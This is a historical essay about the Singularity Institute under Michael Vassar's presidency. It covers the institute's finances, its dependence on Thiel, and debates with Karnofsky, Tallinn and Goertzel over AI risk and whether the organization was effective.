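Work on the papers also went slowly. Shulman thought the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on them, through the Visiting Fellows program or otherwise. A paper on the coherence of human goals appeared at an AGI conference in 2010, and one on software minds and economic growth appeared at a philosophy conference the same year. An outside author took on a paper about philanthropy and AI risk but never delivered it. Several others were still in progress or looking for a publisher more than a year later. Shulman also admitted that the promised system for reporting progress to donors had "failed badly." Vassar's letter had included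 better communication about research among its aims, and the institute fell short of this even with donors who had been told what to expect.

### Reinhart's study of the tax filings

Reinhart was thinking of donating when he wrote *SIAI—An Examination* in 2011. He had never given before and had no connection with the institute. He downloaded its Form 990s for 2002 to 2009 and checked each year's closing balance against the reported income and spending. He found discrepancies of $4.86 in 2004 and $70,179 at the start of 2006. He traced the larger one to expenses that the institute had probably left out of one part of the previous year's return, and concluded that no money was missing.

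His findings for the years around the handover were mostly favorable:

- In 2008, the year of the deficit, Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20%.
- In 2009 it spent less than in 2008, yet held a larger Summit and started the Visiting Fellows program. The theft left it with lower assets at the end of the year than it should have had.
- In 2010 the Summit made a surplus for the first time. Reinhart did not yet have that year's tax return, but people at the institute told him it had been the best year so far for both the amount of donations and the number of donors.

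Total pay for officers had fallen steadily since 2006, even as donations grew. Yudkowsky's salary had gone up, so the other officers' combined pay must have fallen. Reinhart called the institute's use of its funds "highly efficient" and its finances sound, and decided to donate more than he had pledged. Contrary to his expectations, the Summit had not lost money and the donors were not mostly small ones.

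There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this verdict. By his own account, the institute's reserves would not cover a year's work, which is hard to reconcile with sound finances. He also measured productivity by events and programs, because a tax return contains almost nothing about the quality of research. He knew this, and asked how donors could verify the value of the institute's core research in future. He advised the institute to itemize its program spending and to tell supporters more often what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were working on.

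The forms are also easy to misread. In a first draft, Reinhart mistook $83,934 of program spending for a bonus to Yudkowsky, on top of his salary, for finishing his blog posts on rationality. One past donor called this the worst thing they had learned about the institute. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his normal salary, and Reinhart corrected the mistake.

The institute overstated the Summit's value to research in its publicity. It told people in an invitation to the 2010 Summit, which the Lifeboat Foundation republished, that a ticket was a tax-deductible donation and that "almost all" of it would support research and academic work. Yet in February 2011 the staff described the Summit as only slightly profitable. Both statements could be true only if sponsors had paid for nearly all of the event.

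### Pay and the dependence on Thiel

The institute spent most of its money on people. The 2009 figures below come from its tax return, and the early 2011 figures are estimates that its staff gave Karnofsky (2011).

| Person | 2009 | Early 2011, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | $95,550 | $80,000 |
| Vassar | $52,083 | $60,000 |
| Willey | not listed | $50,000 |
| Salamon | not listed | $36,000 |

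Yudkowsky's reported pay fell only because the payroll company had paid one month of his 2010 salary on December 31 instead of January 1, so the 2009 figure covers 13 months. Vassar earned less than Yudkowsky, his best-known researcher, in both years, and one reader of Reinhart's study thought Vassar was not paying himself enough to live in New York or San Francisco. The four salaries for 2011 total $226,000. Together with the fellows program, they made up about four-fifths of the institute's estimated spending of $500,000 a year.

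The institute's income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000. About $250,000 of that, or 36% to 50%, came from Thiel. Without him, the institute would have had $250,000 to $450,000 to cover spending of $500,000, and its reserves could not have covered the gap for long. Thiel had given $125,000 in 2007, under Emerson, so his giving had since doubled.

Under Vassar, the institute's main patron had stayed and increased his support, but the institute still depended on him. But other large donors were starting to appear. In the winter of 2010–11, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined Evans in matching another $125,000 of donations. That campaign also reached its goal and raised $250,000 in all, as much as Thiel had given in a year.

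## How donors, critics and insiders judged the early presidency

The institute received more in donations in 2010 than in any earlier year, but Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors at GiveWell, doubted that giving to the institute was a good use of their money. He said so that June in GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010). At the time, he knew the subject only from talking with Vassar and reading Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky had written before.

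Karnofsky spoke well of Vassar in the post. He named him as one of many people in that community who thought critically about how to do as much good as possible, and said their values overlapped strongly with GiveWell's. Karnofsky also believed that AI carried enormous risks and thought it a shame that many people laughed them off, but he didn't see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor. He planned to attend the 2010 Summit to learn more and encouraged interested readers to do the same.

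That August he explained part of his reasoning in the comments. He said the arguments he heard from the institute's supporters for existential risk charities would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. He preferred projects that expected some tangible result fairly soon, because they could use it to correct their mistakes.

### Pascal's mugging

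The name comes from a thought experiment by Yudkowsky. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill a huge number of people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying. But suppose you decide by expected value, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance he is telling the truth and he threatens a quadrillion people, paying saves an expected thousand lives. If you doubt him more, he can name a bigger number. The puzzle is to explain why paying still seems foolish.

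Some of the institute's supporters similarly argued that the stakes were high enough for even a tiny chance of success to justify a donation. Karnofsky objected when such an argument relied entirely on the size of the stakes and he had no idea of the probability, except that it seemed very low. If he trusted the figures, he would pay to avert even a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths.

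Nick Beckstead, a philosophy graduate student, gave a good reply that compared donating to voting. A voter in a swing state has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't consider voting a Pascal's mugging. Beckstead argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would matter more than a good election result, so a 1 in 10 million chance of doing that, an expected cut of one in a billion, should be worth paying for too. He thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly achieve this much. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect, because many people vote and few work on existential risk. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold, and that anyone who could should reach a different conclusion, so they still had to settle how good the institute was.

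In 2011 Karnofsky tried to express his intuition mathematically in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. Suppose experience tells you that the value of your actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a certain action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Bayes' rule weights each source by the inverse square of its uncertainty, which gives the action an expected value of X/(X² + 1). That is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. So beyond a certain point, a more extravagant claim is a weaker reason to act. But this result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes very large effects almost impossible from the start, and some past efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox, did have very large effects.

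The institute's leaders did not want to rely on tiny probabilities either. Staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that others might use the argument on their behalf but that they did not. Yudkowsky wrote in response to the 2011 post that he had told colleagues "over and over" to stop using it. He thought smarter-than-human AI was very likely to have an extremely large impact and that people could do something about it. Karnofsky later noted that Vassar also rejected the argument. Rejecting it was to their credit, but it meant they had to show that the institute had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

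### The interview of February 2011

By the time of the interview, Karnofsky agreed with the institute that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that Friendly AI, if it came first, would be enormously beneficial. But he doubted that the institute's team would help bring about Friendly AI. He wanted to know whether to tell its existing donors to keep giving or to stop.

Karnofsky thought the institute had few impressive achievements, meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. His examples were patents, publications and commercially viable inventions. The institute's publications were in philosophy, and he questioned their relevance. He argued that people with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into results that outsiders could recognize, even though he did not think that making Friendly AI required such results. He thought that trying to produce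 them would also hold the staff accountable to something besides their own intuitions.

The staff answered that they had often changed direction. They gave the example of Flare, a programming language that might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem to solve. This is a weak excuse for 2009 and 2010, since Flare had ended years earlier. Their better answer was that they were already trying to publish in academic journals and win more prestigious affiliations. They also pointed to Vassar's Persistent Problems Group, which was still only a plan.

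The staff were less willing to pursue patents and products, because anything generally useful for building AGI could help someone else build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky suggested harmless applications such as speech recognition and translation, which might also bring in money and prestige. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing it. Their caution made sense given what they believed, and competing with large companies on translation would have been a strange use of such a small budget. But their caution left outsiders with little technical work to judge.

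Finally, the staff responded to Karnofsky's remark that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission. They named Thiel and Tallinn as supporters and added that Google had hired a friend of the community for its AGI team. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn and said that talking with him might help change his mind.

The staff called Karnofsky's position "a fair perspective as an outsider" and said they had no immediate plans for more money. Murray headed the fellows program and was not the best person to discuss the whole institute's needs, but Vassar had put Karnofsky in touch with him, and Vassar and Willey corrected the notes before publication. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that people at the institute had since implied that it could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how. He still stood by his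 June 2010 assessment.

### Tallinn's endorsement

According to the staff, Tallinn spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He found nobody and became a donor. In May 2011 he discussed his reasons by phone and email, in an exchange that he and Karnofsky edited for publication (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Tallinn said that he knew little of the institute's research output and that its most important contribution "by far" was to have pointed out the problem of Friendly AI. He valued the Summit as a place to spread these ideas. Having programmed for most of his life, he vouched for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. But he wanted them to produce more tools for safe AGI development, such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He also thought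 they had enough money for what they were doing at the time.

Karnofsky compared building such tools so early to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He thought of the risk as a terminal disease, for which starting too early was much better than doing nothing.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and had a different doubt. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei thought that actions meant to defuse it might set it off. Tallinn answered that intelligence had already transformed the planet, so the burden of proof was on people who thought the institute's work could not be useful. This is a good reason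 to take AI seriously, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point, because the urgency of a problem doesn't make a mistaken theory more useful.

The exchange shows that the institute could persuade a technically skilled outsider who had looked for objections, which was some of the evidence Karnofsky had asked for. It was not evidence of useful research, and Tallinn did not claim it was. The exchange also did not cover Vassar's management.

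### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had already published a longer critique of the institute's ideas, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, in October 2010. People influenced by the institute had filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail before it killed everybody. The critique disputed the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to it, will very probably end the human race. Goertzel stressed that he did not object to the institute's existence or to most of its activities.

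He had found no clear argument for this anywhere, so he put together one with four premises from what he had read and heard.

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but great intelligence might bring some empathy with it. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed over time and seem fairly robust. |
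| A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly improves itself and humans can't stop it, is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human. Progress to that point should be fairly gradual. |
| A hard takeoff would very probably end badly for humans unless the AGI was provably friendly at the start. | Unknown. It depends on features of AGI that researchers have yet to identify. |

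Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he thought provable safety was probably unachievable. He argued that a proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising, and that "safety" is too vague to define as a precise mathematical goal. He expected any AGI that could run on realistic hardware to be somewhat unpredictable.

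His alternative was to build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from these experiments, and humanity would then decide what to do next. It might go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He worried more about malicious people using early AGI than about a hard takeoff.

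The best reply to Goertzel is that people learn from experiments only if they survive the mistakes. Tallinn raised this point with Karnofsky the following May, saying that every form of hard takeoff was dangerous because nobody could correct or reverse it. Goertzel's toddlers would be safe if researchers had plenty of warning before an AGI could take off. Without that warning, they might pass the danger point without noticing, and they could infer little about a stronger system from a weak one's good behavior. Goertzel's doubts about proofs also don't make an unproven AGI any safer. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how suddenly AGI would improve, and nobody in 2010 had the evidence to settle that.

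Goertzel had enjoyed all the Summits and thought they had played a major role in advancing society's thinking about the future. He also applauded the institute for inviting speakers who disagreed with it. Vassar can take some of the credit, since two of the five Summits had taken place during his presidency.

### Criticism of the institute's public relations

A complaint from August 2010 was more directly about Vassar's job. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a mathematics graduate student writing on Less Wrong as multifoliaterose argued that the institute's staff were putting people off the subject of existential risk. The student argued that people who hear a speaker make an unbelievable claim come to distrust the speaker's other claims, and then the cause itself. The student had met many smart people who had reacted to Yudkowsky this way.

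The main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Yudkowsky added that he did not know of anyone who could take over his own project. The remark shows how highly he thought of Vassar, but the student thought it made both the man and the cause look ridiculous. The student concluded that donations to the institute probably did more harm than good, and urged donors to hold back until the institute made its staff more careful.

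The student had already raised the matter with Vassar privately, and understood him to say that people who lost interest because of such remarks were too irrational to be worth having. The student admitted that this might be a misunderstanding and invited Vassar to clarify his position publicly. If the account is accurate, Vassar's answer was a bad one, because the institute he led depended on winning over donors and recruits. Shulman gave a better answer, conceding that the institute had done some harm to the cause's reputation but saying he thought its overall effect was positive.

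One commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, who seems to be Yudkowsky, preferred a few really good allies to many mediocre ones who would do nothing. The student responded that people who dismissed Yudkowsky too quickly could still be good researchers. Other readers said Yudkowsky's frankness had won them over, and that hiding his beliefs would look like hypocrisy. Someone also pointed out that the staff had not answered yet because they were busy running that year's Summit.

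The most serious comment came from a reader who thought the institute's trouble went beyond public relations. The reader argued that researchers who study other risks, such as epidemics, learn to justify their claims because they have to persuade peer reviewers and government funders, while the institute had little contact with either. Karnofsky made a similar criticism six months later.

In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, from October 2010, the student called the August posts sincere but in one sense a failure, partly because they had also paid too little attention to public relations. In a 2014 note, the student added that the original post relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. The student still considered the concerns legitimate, but less important than they had seemed.

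### After Vassar's departure

Vassar left in January 2012 to found MetaMed, a personalized medical advice company. Muehlhauser, the executive director, was now in charge. He had joined the institute as an intern only in April 2011.

That May Karnofsky published his longest assessment, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)", on Less Wrong. Much of it was about ideas, including his view that AGI could work as a tool that gives advice instead of an agent that acts on its own goals. But he also judged the organization by its track record, most of which dated from before Muehlhauser:

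- The staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than Friendly AI, such as Less Wrong posts and rationality training.
- They believed they were unusually rational but had not tested this by trying for achievements that outsiders would recognize.
- The theft of 2009 amounted to 22% of that year's budget of $541,080, which he called a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both.
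- He had found no public statement from Thiel or Kurzweil that supported the institute's specific views. From their talks at the Summits, he thought they disagreed with it.

The last point weakens one of the staff's answers from 2011 and is consistent with Thiel's remarks at the 2009 Summit. Karnofsky thought that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than giving it. He had a good impression of the new leaders, but they had not been there long enough for him to judge.

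Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or ones that the institute had not answered in clear writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that when he phoned the institute's advisors after his appointment, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had no management experience, but found that he could solve most problems by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved them before, and doing what they said. Many of his improvements cost very little, so he did not accept that a lack of money had held his predecessors back.

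As the new director, Muehlhauser had an interest in making the past look bad, but he gave specific examples and credited Willey, Vassar's chief operating officer, with important improvements before Muehlhauser's time, such as consolidating the bank accounts. Another commenter thought the institute's record was normal for a charity. He had seen the same thing at Wikimedia and elsewhere, and in his experience charities often took years to grow from groups of enthusiasts into professional organizations.

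Insiders disagreed about the purpose of the Visiting Fellows program. One wrote that its main purpose was to develop people for useful roles, including as replacements for the existing management. Another replied that its internal scoring system gave points for conference papers and popularity on Less Wrong, but none for administrative work or improving the organization.

Yudkowsky gave the most damaging verdict from inside the institute. He wrote that he had known he could not run it himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it "didn't succeed in doing so either". He said it survived until it could hire Muehlhauser only because the funding kept coming. He named nobody, but he was describing a period when he was busy with Friendly AI research and his blog posts on rationality. He wrote most of those posts under Emerson, so the remark covers Emerson, and it is hard to read it as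 excluding Vassar, who was president until after Muehlhauser's appointment.

Timelines also presents Vassar's presidency as an interval between those of two more successful leaders. Its overview lists Emerson's main achievements and credits Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors, but its entry for Vassar gives only his title and dates.
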